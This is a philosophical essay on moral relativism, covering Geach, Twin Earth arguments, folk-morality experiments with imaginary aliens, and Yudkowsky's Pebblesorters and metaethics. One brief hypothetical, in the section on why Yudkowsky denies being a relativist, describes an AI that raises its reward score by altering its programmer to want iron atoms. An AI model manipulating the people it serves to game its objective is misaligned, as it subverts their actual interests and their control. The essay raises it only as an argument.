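Another reply starts from the idea that nothing is simply good. Peter Geach defended this idea in *Good and Evil*, which Philippa Foot reprinted in a 1967 collection. He contrasts "red" with "big". If I can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with better eyesight can see that it is a car, we can work out together that it is a red car. But if a big flea were simply something that is big and is a flea, it would also be a big animal, since fleas are animals. "Good" is like "big", since two people couldn't work out that something is a good car by one of them seeing that it is good and the other seeing that it is a car.

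Geach concludes that a thing can be good or bad only as a thing of a particular kind. He thinks it would be senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad *event*. It was a bad thing to happen to a living creature, a good fate for someone who hoped people would worship him as a god, and either a good or a bad act by the murderers.

This resembles Harman's claim that nobody is tall, period, but Geach thinks we need to supply a kind of thing, not a person or a moral standard. He compares "good" to "the square of". We can't multiply every number by the same number to get its square, but "the square of" is not ambiguous, and the square of 7 is not a matter of opinion. In the same way, once we know what kind of thing we are talking about, whether it is a good one does not depend on anyone's tastes.

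Geach also rejected the view, common among Oxford philosophers at the time, that "good" is primarily a word for commending. Someone who calls a man a good burglar or a good cut-throat is usually describing him, not commending him. This makes it less obvious how to translate the islanders' word. If the islanders mean "good warrior" and the missionary means "good Christian", they may not disagree, since a meek person could be a bad warrior and a good Christian. Both commend people, but that isn't enough for a disagreement, because they may be commending them as different things.

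Freiman uses Geach's idea to answer Horgan and Timmons. He suggests that a morally good person is someone who is good *as a human being*, and that what this involves depends on the natural properties of human beings, not on which properties happen to regulate people's use of "good". If the inhabitants of both planets are human in the relevant respects, they can therefore disagree about what makes a human being good.

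We can say what a good hygrometer is if we know what hygrometers are for, but, as Geach admits, it is much harder to say what a good human being is. Hare could reply that the missionary and the islanders disagree about exactly this. Horgan and Timmons also give Twin Earthlings different emotions from ours, so it matters whether they are human in the relevant respects. If they are not, what makes one of them good might differ from what makes a human being good, just as a big flea is a different size from a big elephant, and in that case their disagreement with us would again disappear.

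### "Good by their standard"

Suppose the people of an island apply one of their words to collecting scalps. If that word translates as "good", a traveller can report that they think collecting scalps is good. A missionary who thinks it isn't good disagrees with them about the same question, and neither side has to name a standard. The question may still have no correct answer. Boyd would say it has one if the islanders' word and "good" refer to the same property, but for Hare the dispute may be only a clash between people who commend incompatible ways of life.

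If the word does not translate as "good", a traveller who said that collecting scalps is "good by their standard" would be reporting a property other than goodness, and the missionary could agree that collecting scalps has it. Asking "good according to whom?" would be like asking which planet's "water" someone meant. The question would clear up an ambiguity, but it wouldn't show that goodness is relative. On Putnam's view, XYZ, the liquid that people on Twin Earth call "water", isn't water at all, even relative to Twin Earth.

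"Good" would need an index if it had the same meaning in both communities but referred to different properties, the way "I" refers to different people depending on the speaker. Horgan and Timmons think a realist can't accept that "good" works this way, but a contextualist can. The contextualist still has to explain why the islanders' word means the same as ours even though the two communities don't apply their words to the same acts.

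A more promising explanation is that the two words have a similar normative role, meaning that people use them in similar ways when deciding, praising and blaming. Elliott and Isserow imagine that Kano's people call an act "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise, and say that "obligatory" acts help people lose fat and live longer. We would probably conclude that Kano's people were talking about fitness. Other cases are less clear, such as aliens who sort pebbles into correct and incorrect heaps, or communities whose words share a role but differ in reference. Philosophers have used the case of such communities as a test of realism. But anyone who describes an act as "moral by their standard" has already, to some extent, taken a position on translation. A community also has standards for grammar, cooking and dress, and we can identify one of its standards as the moral one only if we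 think it does something like what morality does for us.

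## An experiment with imaginary extraterrestrials

Many arguments about relativism appeal to what ordinary people would say. Lyons and Streiffer think most people would deny that both sides in a moral disagreement can be right, whereas Harman concluded from conversations about Martians that a fair number of his students were relativists. Sarkissian's *Aspects of Folk Morality* (2016) observes that realists and their opponents mostly agree that ordinary moral talk is objectivist. Realists then try to show that it is correct, while error theorists argue that it is mistaken.

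Psychologists usually count someone as an objectivist about a moral question if that person thinks at least one side in a disagreement about it must be wrong. The early studies that Sarkissian and colleagues review found many objectivists by this measure. In 2004 Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues told children about Sarah, who thinks it is okay to hit and kick other children, and Sophie, who thinks it isn't. All the five- and seven-year-olds and 94% of the nine-year-olds thought only one of the girls could be right. In 2008 Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley told adults that another participant disagreed with them about a moral statement, and 70% replied that the other person was surely mistaken.

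Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that these results depended on how similar the two people were. People who hear two Americans disagree about whether January is a winter month will also say that one of them must be wrong, but this doesn't mean they think January is a winter month in Australia.

### One killing and three judges

In their first study, Sarkissian and colleagues gave 223 students at Baruch College in New York short descriptions of two crimes. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive, and Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. The students imagined that a classmate thought the act was wrong and someone else thought it was permissible. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong.

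For some students, the second judge was Sam, an ordinary student at their own college. For others it was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. According to the full description in *Folk Moral Objectivism* (Sousa, Allard and colleagues, 2021), Pentars feel no love, friendship, pleasure or pain. They cooperate very efficiently, but if killing other Pentars is the best way to make pentagons, they kill them at once and then reshape the bodies.

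The mean rating was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. So the students tended to think that somebody had to be wrong when two classmates disagreed, and that both could be right when a classmate disagreed with a Pentar. But ratings varied widely in every group, with standard deviations above 2 on a seven-point scale.

The same pattern appeared more weakly among 151 students at the National University of Singapore. The second judge's identity accounted for about 4% of the variation in their answers, compared with 16% in New York. In another study, 61 students at the College of Charleston rated all three judges. Their mean ratings still differed, at 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7, even though people often stop treating cases differently when they see them side by side and realize that they have been biased.

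To check whether students would say that a Mamilon could be right about anything, Sarkissian and colleagues told 88 students at Duke University about disagreements between a classmate and a Mamilon. Some were moral, such as whether it was wrong of a man to rob his employer, the Red Cross, to pay for a second holiday. Others were about whether pasta grows on trees or Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter. The mean rating was 3.3 for the moral disagreements and 5.5 for the others.

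The students might also have taken "wrong" to mean "unreasonable". So 90 more Duke students rated either whether at least one of the two beliefs must be *incorrect* or whether at least one person must have *no good reason* for their belief. On the first question, the mean was 2.9 for moral beliefs and 4.7 for non-moral ones. On the second, it was 4.4 for moral beliefs and 3.0 for non-moral ones. The students were evidently distinguishing truth from justification, but their answers are slightly strange. If a Mamilon's belief is correct because it fits Mamilon values, he would seem to have an excellent reason for it, since he presumably knows those values. Perhaps some students took a "good reason" to be a morally good one.

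The main result has held up well. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019) mentions a successful replication with children. It also describes a 2018 project in which Cova and colleagues tried to replicate 40 studies in experimental philosophy and succeeded with about 70%. The study by Sarkissian and colleagues was one of the successes.

But cultural difference alone may not be enough to make people relativists. In 2004 Shaun Nichols asked undergraduates about John and Fred, members of different cultures who disagree about whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it. Most of the students sided with one of them. (The figure is 78% according to Sarkissian and colleagues, but 57% in Sarkissian's later survey.) Nichols did not describe the two cultures, whereas Sarkissian and colleagues deliberately made theirs vivid.

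### The killer's standard and the judge's

In their fourth study, Sarkissian and colleagues varied the agent as well as the judge. For half of the 118 participants, the man who killed his child was American and the man with the knife was a student at their own college. For the other half, the first man was Algerian and the second was a student in Algiers. Each participant considered all three judges. The judge's identity had a large effect on the ratings, but the agent's had no main effect. Participants were especially likely to say that someone must be wrong when the agent was local and both judges were students.

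Sarkissian and colleagues conclude that people apply different standards to different judges, and not the standard of the person who acted. The effect of the judge's identity is evidence for appraiser relativism and against agent relativism, but the lack of an effect of the agent's identity is not. Agent relativists think that what Horace did is right or wrong by Horace's standard, so if two judges disagree about it, one of them is wrong, whether Horace is American, Algerian or a Pentar. An agent relativist should therefore have given the same answer every time, as a realist should. To find out whether people are agent relativists, we have to ask them whether the act itself was wrong.

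The experiment also does not test Harman's claim about his Martians. The Pentars only comment on killings by human beings. Nobody asked the students whether it would be wrong of a Pentar to kill someone.

### What the other judge understands

Sousa and colleagues suspect that many of the apparent relativists thought the Mamilon and the Pentar had misunderstood what happened. A Mamilon who is told that Dylan stabbed someone might imagine a punishment, or a ritual the victim had agreed to. The Mamilon and the classmate would then be judging different acts, so both could be right even if there is only one true morality.

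Sousa and colleagues began by repeating the experiment with 615 American adults, and the means were 5.8, 4.9 and 4.3. They also asked what participants had assumed about the second judge. Participants mostly assumed that the American student understood that people don't want someone to stab or kill them (5.7 out of 7). They were less sure about the Mamilon (4.5), and tended to doubt it about the Pentar (3.4). Participants who thought the judge understood this were more likely to say that somebody must be wrong. This is only a correlation, though, and the judge's identity still made a difference after the researchers controlled for this assumption.

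The mean for the Pentar was now above the midpoint of the scale. Age may explain this, since the original participants were students and this group had an average age of 38. Sarkissian cites research by Beebe and Sackris in which people aged 17 to 29 gave fewer objectivist answers than younger teenagers or people over 30.

In their second study, Sousa and colleagues ruled out some alternative interpretations. The child was now healthy, the passer-by was innocent and did not consent, and the second judge thought the act was not wrong "even if Americans think it is wrong". The 244 participants could say that only the American who condemned the act was correct, that both judges were correct, or that there was no truth of the matter. The proportion who chose the first answer was 82% when the other judge was also American, 74% when he was a Mamilon and 53% when he was a Pentar.

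The third study, with 238 participants, used three kinds of Pentar. When the Pentar had human feelings and understood that people hate being stabbed because it hurts, 74% of participants said that only the American was correct. The share was 70% when the Pentar had the understanding but not the feelings, and 48% when they had neither. The answers therefore depended mainly on whether the Pentar understood why people hate being stabbed.

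This is a serious objection to the original experiment, but the new experiment also has problems. Sousa and colleagues left out the pentagons, so their aliens no longer had a goal that competed with human values. Participants may have found it easier to dismiss an alien who merely lacked feelings than one who cared about something else. An assessor relativist or an expressivist could also answer "only the American is correct", since both can condemn a stabbing and reject the opinion of anyone who approves of it. So the high percentages are evidence that people don't think both judges are right, but not that people are realists.

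The last two studies are more informative about agent relativism because the person who acts is a Mamilon and his society approves of what he does. An outsider says it is wrong anyway. In the first study, 88% of participants agreed with the outsider about a father who killed his healthy child for being unattractive, but only 58% agreed if the child had a deadly, contagious disease. In the second, the outsider said the act was wrong independently of any cultural norms, and the figures were 92% and 37%. In that study, 81% also agreed with him about an elder who stabbed an innocent man to show his power. Fewer than half agreed if the stabbing was a rite of passage or a punishment for robbery.

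Sousa and colleagues conclude that people consider harm objectively wrong when they think it is unjust. Mamilon norms permit all these acts, so if participants had judged them by the standard of the agent's group, they should have rejected the outsider's verdict every time.

### Both right and still disagreeing

In a 2018 paper, Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe also repeated the original experiment, but added a question about whether the two judges disagreed. According to Beebe's *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism* (2021), when the judges came from different cultures, participants were less likely to say that one of them must be wrong, but just as likely to say that they disagreed. By "disagree", Khoo and Knobe mean that each person can appropriately reject the other's claim by saying "No".

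This finding bears on Lyons's complaint that Alice and Barbara don't really disagree if both can be right. If ordinary people think that two judges can disagree without either being wrong, contextualists may be describing moral disputes much as ordinary people do. Khoo and Knobe suggest that each speaker is proposing a change to the norms of the conversation, and that the proposals are incompatible. Beebe thinks their account can also cover people who are not in the same conversation, but it is less clear how, because a student in New York and a Pentar have no shared norms to change.

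Beebe argues that contextualism explains the whole pattern of results better than its rivals do:

- If moral claims were true or false regardless of anyone's standard, it should not matter where the second judge came from.
- If "That is wrong" just meant "I disapprove of that", neither judge would have to be mistaken, even when both were classmates.
- If assessor relativism were correct, participants should have applied their own standard. Their own standard surely forbids killing a child for being ugly, so they should have said that the Pentar was wrong.

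For a contextualist, two classmates who share a standard contradict each other, but a classmate and a Pentar may not.

This argument assumes that participants understood the question and that their answers reflect what moral words mean. Sousa and colleagues give reason to doubt the first assumption. The experimenters may also have mistranslated the Pentars. If Pentars sort actions by how many pentagons they produce, the word translated as "permissible" may not mean that. The Pentar and the classmate could then both be right because they are talking about different properties, as people on Earth and Twin Earth are when they talk about "water". A participant who thought this would say that neither judge had to be wrong, but would not be a relativist.

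### Whether the questions measure relativism

Even Beebe concludes that the usual question measures only whether people think two conflicting claims can both be true, not whether they are objectivists. Sarah and Sophie presumably live in the same society, so someone who thinks morality depends on a society's norms should say, as an objectivist would, that only one of them is right. Similarly, if two Americans disagree about which side of the road people should drive on in America, one of them is wrong, even though traffic rules depend on people.

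Pölzler and Wright raise further doubts. When people say that a judge is "correct", they may just mean that they agree with him. They may also have no opinion about whether morality is objective and choose whichever answer seems most reasonable. And the scenarios, a child killed for being ugly and aliens obsessed with pentagons, may be too unrealistic or too funny to show much about how people think about real moral questions.

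Answers about more realistic questions vary widely. Most of Goodwin and Darley's participants treated statements about robbery, cheating and racial discrimination as true or false, but statements about abortion, assisted suicide and stem cell research as opinions. Participants also became more objectivist about a moral issue when Goodwin and Darley falsely told them that their classmates largely agreed about it.

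In 2018 Jennifer Wright asked participants more directly whether the wrongness of an act depends on each person's beliefs, on the community's beliefs, or on the act itself regardless of what anyone thinks. Beebe considers this the best measure so far. About 78% of participants chose the act itself for some issues but not for others, a mixture Pölzler and Wright call metaethical pluralism. Their own study offered a wider range of theories, and roughly nine answers in ten were non-objectivist. But they admit that their list contained many more non-objectivist options than objectivist ones, which may have inflated the result.

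Beebe objects that pluralism describes the answers without explaining them. It would be odd if "wrong" had one kind of meaning when people discuss murder and another when they discuss abortion. A simpler possibility is that people are more willing to call others mistaken when they feel more certain themselves.

### Whipping on two ships

In *The bridges between 'is' and 'ought'*, Quintelier (2011) criticizes the fourth study by Sarkissian and colleagues because an American and an Algerian differ much less than a classmate and a Pentar do. Participants may also have imagined that the same act had different consequences in different places. For example, they might have thought that letting every child live would lead to famine in a society with very little food. With Delphine De Smet and Daniel Fessler, Quintelier designed a study that kept the act and its setting almost the same and changed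 only the agent's moral standard.

The study is about two cargo ships in international waters. Both have American crews, and both sail under a flag whose laws allow officers to whip sailors or deprive them of food. Everyone on Mr Williams's ship thinks whipping is an appropriate punishment, and nobody on Mr Johnson's ship does. Each officer finds a sailor drunk on duty and gives him five lashes.

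Of the 950 participants whose answers Quintelier classified, 43.9% thought both whippings were permissible and 36.6% thought both were wrong. Another 17.3% answered as agent relativists would, saying that Williams's was permissible and Johnson's was wrong. Only 2.2% said the reverse, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the 17.3%.

Participants also assessed remarks by two sailors. Marc, who works on Williams's ship, says that what Johnson did was permissible. Peter, who works on Johnson's ship, says that what Williams did was permissible.

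| Marc's remark about Johnson | Peter's remark about Williams | Whose standard the answers follow | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Neither ship's in particular | 37.5% |
| False | False | Neither ship's in particular | 21.3% |
| False | True | The officer's | 14.4% |
| True | False | The speaker's | 8.7% |
| Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false | None | 12.7% |
| One true or false, the other neither | | Unclear | 5.4% |

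These results are awkward for Beebe, because contextualists would expect the truth of each remark to depend on the speaker's standard, and only 8.7% of participants answered that way (Indian participants more often than Americans). But Peter's remark is peculiar, because he calls whipping permissible when nobody on his ship thinks it is appropriate. Participants may have assumed that he was only reporting what the other ship's standard allows, in which case his remark would be true even on a contextualist view.

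The percentage of agent relativists may be too high as well. Everyone on Williams's ship accepts whipping as a punishment, presumably including the sailor who was drunk. Someone who believes in a single morality for everybody can still think it is worse to whip a man who rejects the punishment than one who accepts it. Garnett's example of people who eat their dead parents illustrated the same point.

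### What popular opinion can settle

These studies pose the greatest threat to error theorists such as J. L. Mackie. As Sarkissian points out, if many people make no claim to objectivity when they call an act wrong, they are not making the error that Mackie attributes to them.

Realists would lose a smaller advantage. Some of them, such as David Brink, argue that we should start by assuming that morality is objective because it seems so to us. As evidence, Brink points out that we do not say murder is wrong "for Spike". Pölzler and Wright reply that philosophers who rely on such examples should consider several kinds of cases, including euthanasia and smoking in public places.

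Ordinary speech is also weaker evidence for realism than it may seem. People usually say that an act is wrong without naming a standard, but they might be leaving out one that they share. Sarkissian cites Stephen Finlay's comparison with a rugby captain who tells the team which play they ought to run, without adding "if you want to win", because everybody knows that they do. The comparison does not show that people *are* leaving out a moral standard, since they also say that 2,377 is prime without naming a standard, and whether a number is prime does not depend on one.

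Surveys cannot show whether morality is relative, because almost everybody can be wrong, as they were about simultaneity before Einstein. Even if every student in New York had said that the Pentar could be right about Horace, a realist could reply that they were all mistaken.

Some influences on people's answers also seem to have little to do with the truth. Pölzler and Wright cite research by Rose and Nichols in which a stronger desire to punish wrongdoers made people more objectivist. This desire would presumably have the same effect whether or not morality was objective. The finding does little to support relativism, though, because a weak desire to punish is no better evidence for relativism than a strong one is for objectivism.

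Popular opinion has more authority over what moral words mean, because their meaning depends on how people use them. But people can use a word correctly without having a good theory of it, as most English speakers do with "I". To find out whether "wrong" refers to the speaker's standard, it may be more useful to observe whether people take back their earlier moral claims when they change their views than to ask them whether a Pentar could be right.

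## Aliens who care only about heaps of pebbles

The artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that an alien whose values differ enough from ours doesn't disagree with us about right and wrong at all. His story *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) is about a species called the Pebblesorters, who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They eat, mate and take part in their economy to sort more pebbles. None of them can say what makes a heap correct.

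Their early heaps were small, with 23 or 29 pebbles. Three thousand years ago a leader called Biko built a heap of 91 and declared it correct, and his admirers built many more. Over the following centuries, educated Pebblesorters came to feel that 91 was incorrect. They eventually scattered all these heaps, including Biko's original of 91 different gemstones. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, and even his own country reluctantly agreed to stop building heaps of 1,957.

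The correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles. Neither 91 (7 × 13) nor 1,957 (19 × 103) is prime, and the philosopher had displayed the two factors of 1,957. Yudkowsky doesn't explain the pattern, and at least one reader missed it until someone else pointed it out.

Some Pebblesorters, the Heap Relativists, think that opinions about heaps have drifted at random, and that the drift looks like progress only because people condemn whatever differs from their own practice. They take the disagreement about large heaps as proof that nothing makes a heap of 91 *really* incorrect. But if the correct heaps are the prime ones, 91 was incorrect when Biko built it, whatever he and his followers believed. A summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2012) describes the story as a parable about a society that doesn't understand what its own values are.

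The Heap Relativists make a better point when they warn against building artificial intelligences, which might favour heaps of 8. A machine could know everything about prime numbers and still build heaps of 8 if its designers had given it that goal. Most Pebblesorters find the warning absurd. They argue that fish build no heaps and their own closest relatives build heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally an incorrect 9, so a superintelligence would surely see that 8 is incorrect. But there can be a fact about which heaps are correct even if some intelligent beings, such as this machine, don't care about it.

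### Right and p-right

When a Pebblesorter splits a heap of 38 pebbles into two heaps of 19, Yudkowsky calls this "p-right" and says it is what a Pebblesorter "p-should" do. We can agree that it is p-right, because 19 is prime and 38 isn't. A Pebblesorter who learned English could likewise agree that it is right to save a child from a train, yet have no interest in doing what is right. Neither we nor the Pebblesorter would have made a mistake that the other could correct.

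Yudkowsky says something similar about natural selection. An old elephant starves to death when it wears out its last set of teeth. Natural selection doesn't aim at what is good, so nobody thinks this shows that it has a mistaken theory of goodness.

Yudkowsky explains what "right" does name in *The Meaning of Right* (2008) by describing a simple machine for saving a child's life. The machine works backwards from situations in which the child lives and labels every action that leads to one. He thinks people plan in a similar way, but our label depends on a huge number of questions, such as whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and whether they control their own lives. It also depends on which moral arguments would sway us if we heard them. Yudkowsky calls all this a computation and says nobody could write it down.

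Even if a property depends on a computation in our heads, we can still be wrong about it. Yudkowsky imagines minds that automatically perceive the remainder when a number of objects is divided by five. To such minds, a group of 17 apples would resemble a group of 2 in a way they couldn't explain. They might wrongly suppose that a group of apples has a remainder the way it has a weight. But they would be right that the two groups have the same remainder, and anyone who denied it would be wrong.

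So "right", like Fred's word "sexy", names a fixed function that takes a situation as input, not a person whose values we must look up. If Yudkowsky is correct, we don't need to ask "according to whom?"

### A pill that makes everyone love murder

Even if our values determine which function "right" names, it doesn't follow that what is right would change if our values did. Similarly, if we started using the name "Mars" for Venus, neither planet would change.

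"Neil Armstrong" and "the first person to walk on the Moon" refer to the same man. If Buzz Aldrin had climbed down the ladder first, he would have been the first person to walk on the Moon, but he would not have been Neil Armstrong. Philosophers call a name like "Neil Armstrong" a *rigid designator* because it refers to the same thing in every possible situation we use it to describe (provided the thing exists there).

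Neil Armstrong has that name because his parents chose it. If they had called him George, Neil Armstrong would still have walked on the Moon, but people would have used a different name to say so. His parents' choice explains why the name refers to him, but that choice isn't part of what we say about him when we use the name.

The philosopher Richard Chappell reads Yudkowsky as holding, roughly, that to call an act right is to say that it promotes certain things, such as happiness and survival. On this reading, the word has that meaning because we value those things, or would value them on reflection, but someone who calls an act right isn't saying anything about what we value.

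In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Is Morality Given?* (2008), Subhan thinks that morality is only preference. His opponent, Obert, insists that if someone gave him a pill that made him want to commit murder, murder would still be wrong. Neither character speaks for Yudkowsky, but he agrees with Obert about the pill. In *The Meaning of Right*, he says that if someone slipped him such a pill, he might kill people, but something other than morality would then be controlling his actions.

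Now suppose that everyone takes the pill, and that they all love murder and are glad that they do. Whether the sentence "Murder is wrong" is true could depend on who says it or on which world they are describing:

| Who says "Murder is wrong" | Describing a world where people hate murder | Describing a world where everyone loves murder |
|---|---|---|
| People with our values | True | True |
| People who have taken the pill | False | False |

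The answer is the same across each row because neither group uses "wrong" to talk about what the people in a world happen to want. It differs between rows because the speakers' values determine which property their word refers to. When we ask whether murder would still be wrong if everyone had taken the pill, we use our own word to describe the second world, so the answer is yes. The altered people now speak a slightly different language, so they also say something true when they call murder "right".

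If "wrong" meant "whatever people in that world disapprove of", the sentence would be true in the first column and false in the second, whoever said it. In *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?* (2013), a discussion of Yudkowsky's posts, one participant argues that rigidity explains why this reading seems mistaken. People who imagine wanting to murder children don't conclude that doing so would then be moral. Another participant replies that their own morality does seem to change when they imagine such things. The first reaction is probably much more common, but it is hardly evidence for Yudkowsky's view in particular, since moral realists expect it too.

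It is also hard to say what counts as a pill. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Tom McCabe asks what an AI should do if someone reprogrammed everybody, including the victims, to like murder. Another reader would want the AI to change everyone back, and wouldn't take murder-lovers' moral arguments seriously. McCabe warns that someone born in 1800 could have dismissed every argument against slavery in the same way.

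Yudkowsky can reply that the function includes the arguments that would sway us. So a defender of slavery in 1800 may have been wrong by his own standard, if good arguments would have changed his mind. A change of mind caused by a pill wouldn't count, because a pill isn't an argument. But for Yudkowsky, what counts as an argument also depends on the function. When a person begins to find new considerations convincing, it could be very hard for her to tell whether she has learned something about what is right or has begun to use "right" for something else.

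### Why he is not a relativist, by his own account

*Morality as Fixed Computation* is a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had suggested that, in Yudkowsky's view, "I should do X" means that I would attempt to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejects this summary and uses two calculators to explain why. When someone presses 2, + and 3 on an ordinary calculator, it works out 2 + 3. A self-predicting calculator instead works out what it will display when someone presses those keys. Whatever it displays, whether 5 or 19, will be a correct prediction.

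Yudkowsky says we resemble the ordinary calculator. We ask what will save our friends from harm, or how everyone can have more fun. We don't ask what we are going to decide, as if deciding something made it right.

He came to this view by thinking about an AI that tries to give its programmer whatever the programmer wants. Suppose its score rises with how strongly the programmer wants something and how much of it there is. If the programmer weakly wants something scarce, and the AI can supply only 20 units, the score is 20. If the AI first alters the programmer to want iron atoms strongly, and then supplies 30 of them, the score is 60. Most of us wouldn't call this an improvement, though one reader said that being made blissful by iron atoms sounded fine. So we evidently don't judge a future just by whether the people in it get what they want at the time.

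Yudkowsky takes the same view of consistency in another 2008 post, "No License To Be Human". He denies that reflective consistency justifies anyone's values, including ours. A Pebblesorter might think carefully about its values, find no conflict among them and be pleased to have them, but on his view this would not entitle it to act on them. If consistency did justify values, we would be like the self-predicting calculator, and whatever we ended up endorsing would be right because we had endorsed it. Yudkowsky thinks the reason to pull a child off the tracks is that the child will live, and that reflective humans' approval of saving children is not a further reason.

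Yudkowsky is therefore happy to say that humans are better than Pebblesorters, because we care about sentient lives and they don't. The Pebblesorters are p-better than us, but he sees no reason to care about that. One reader complained that this makes "humans are better" an empty boast, since Yudkowsky has used human values to define "better". That seems a little unfair, because it isn't trivial that a species cares about sentient lives, and we could discover that humans care about them less than we thought. But the comparison gives a Pebblesorter no reason to be embarrassed.

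In *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* (2010), a critic argues that Yudkowsky's theory is relativist because it refers explicitly to particular agents, namely humans. Yudkowsky agrees that such a theory would be relativist, but denies that his theory does this. He holds that facts about humans explain why the word "right" names a particular function, but that the function itself doesn't mention humans. The critic grants that changing humans would not change what is right, but still thinks the theory is relativist.

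### Whether this is contextualism

The critic has a point, because a contextualist can say the same things about the pill. In Dreier's theory, the property that "wrong" refers to need not involve the speaker, so a contextualist who hates murder can truly say that it would be wrong even if he loved it. Rigidity therefore doesn't distinguish Yudkowsky from Dreier, only from people who think "wrong" means whatever is disapproved of in the situation being discussed.

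Chappell says that this kind of theory only moves relativity from what "right" means to the explanation of why it means that. He thinks that our preferences shouldn't play a role even in that explanation. If they do, a person can know that her deepest values are right, whatever they turn out to be, just because they determine what she calls right. He finds it implausible that anyone could be infallible in this way.

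Subhan raises a related problem for Obert by describing the Space Cannibals, a species descended from carnivores who always keep their oaths and think killing is fun. No fact or argument could persuade them that murder is wrong. Obert says they are mistaken and guesses that they have a bad axiom. Subhan then asks whether human beings might be incurably mistaken about morality in the same way, and Obert has to admit that they might be. Yudkowsky can avoid this admission by saying that the Space Cannibals are not talking about wrongness. But a person who worries that our whole species may have bad values will suspect that Yudkowsky has ruled out the worry by definition.

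He does allow for many mistakes of a more ordinary kind. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) he replies to an example of Chappell's, in which Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. Chappell argues that if Bob's claim is true just when Bob's norms prohibit abortion, and we suppose that they do, then Sally has no reason to deny the claim.

Yudkowsky answers that Bob has no direct access to what his own morality implies and could easily be wrong about it. Yudkowsky compares that morality to a small computer program, with six states and two symbols, that writes more than 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stops. Bob might have false beliefs about what fetuses are aware of, or be confused about consciousness and so misjudge who counts as a person. His Christian upbringing might also still influence him, even though he now thinks it shouldn't. Sally can point out any of these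 mistakes.

This is a good account of how people can be wrong about their own values, but Chappell meant a case where Bob's norms really do prohibit abortion and Sally's really do permit it. Yudkowsky accepts that Bob and Sally would then only *think* they disagreed. Contextualists face the same problem with Jack and Jill. Chappell adds that some people are too irrational to be persuaded by any argument. If Bob held an inconsistent view that only brain surgery could change, Chappell would call him mistaken. He doubts that Yudkowsky could say the same if Bob's morality depends on what arguments would actually persuade Bob.

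Yudkowsky still differs from Dreier, who treats "wrong" as a single word that everyone shares, like "I". Yudkowsky treats "right" and "p-right" as two different words. English speakers always use "right" to refer to the same function, just as they always use "prime" to refer to the same numbers, so on this account he is an invariantist. But this works only if English speakers all have the same function in mind. If Bob and Sally don't, he has to say either that they speak two languages that sound alike or that they speak one language in which "wrong" depends on the speaker, and it is hard to see what difference the choice makes.

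### A war over the galaxy

Suppose humans and Pebblesorters go to war for control of the galaxy. One of Yudkowsky's readers asks why a negotiator couldn't end the war by pointing out that the humans are acting as they ought and the Pebblesorters as they p-ought. Both sides would agree with this and keep fighting. Most people would say the two sides are fighting because they disagree about what is right, and it sounds odd to say that such bitter enemies agree about everything.

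People can fight without disagreeing about any fact. Humans and Pebblesorters both know that there is only one galaxy, and that the Pebblesorters would fill it with heaps containing prime numbers of pebbles. Yudkowsky compares the two sides to a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible and another that makes as many pencils as possible. The machines may compete for the same metal, but they don't disagree about anything. They are just "different optimization processes", which steer the world towards different results.

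He allows that someone could use the word "disagreement" more broadly, to cover cases where two agents have nothing to say to each other. Stevenson would, since humans and Pebblesorters have conflicting interests. Gibbard could say that the two groups have incompatible plans for the galaxy. So the claim that they have nothing to disagree about is too strong, and it is more defensible to say that neither side has to be mistaken about what is right.

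Humans and the Pebblesorters may have plenty to negotiate about. In *The Meaning of Right*, three people find a pie, and one of them, a psychopath, insists on having all of it. Yudkowsky says that a fair division is a third each, and that the psychopath's refusal doesn't make some other division fair. The three might still reach a settlement through politics and game theory, but that wouldn't mean they agreed about values. A treaty that gave the Pebblesorters the asteroids would be this kind of settlement.

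Some readers expected more from Yudkowsky's view. One argued that the whole point of a non-relativist morality is to arbitrate between groups with different interests, which a morality that only one group cares about can't do. But realism may not help much in practice, because a Pebblesorter could accept a proof that filling the galaxy with heaps is wrong for everyone and still keep building them. Realists could say that the Pebblesorter was ignoring a reason that applied to it, which Yudkowsky can't say.

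The Pebblesorters may also be an unusually favourable example for Yudkowsky. Heaps of pebbles are so unlike anything we call moral that we can easily believe a Pebblesorter is talking about something other than morality. This is harder to believe of the Space Cannibals, who have oaths, executions and a strong sense of honour. When Subhan imagines them landing on Earth and laughing as they slit human throats, many people will agree with Obert that they are wrong about murder, not merely pursuing something else. It is even harder to believe that the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth are talking about something else, because their word guides their lives much as "right" guides ours.

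### Whether human beings share one standard

Yudkowsky's denial of relativism depends heavily on how alike human beings are. He offers only "cause to hope" for agreement. Human brains share a common design, and our moral arguments rely on common intuitions, such as a liking for symmetry and simplicity. If three ordinary people find a pie, all of them will think of dividing it equally. He thinks people who argue about right and wrong are comparing rough guesses about what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. Those beliefs might be much closer together than their current ones.

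Bob and Sally don't need identical standards either. Yudkowsky has them say that their meanings may be similar "up to the third decimal place", which is enough if the small differences don't change the answer about abortion. They should assume they are discussing the same question until they have evidence that they aren't. He thinks telling another human that the two of you are only different optimization processes is an extreme step, and he advises against taking it just because you dislike someone's arguments.

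Yudkowsky thinks even a psychopath shares our moral standard if, once fully informed, the psychopath would choose to be cured. Readers of *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* doubted that this test would favour him. One thought that many ordinary people would take a pill to *become* psychopaths, at least if it had few social consequences. Another asked whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay person that, if fully informed, they would take a pill to change their orientation. It isn't obvious how to decide which differences between people are defects unless we already know what is right.

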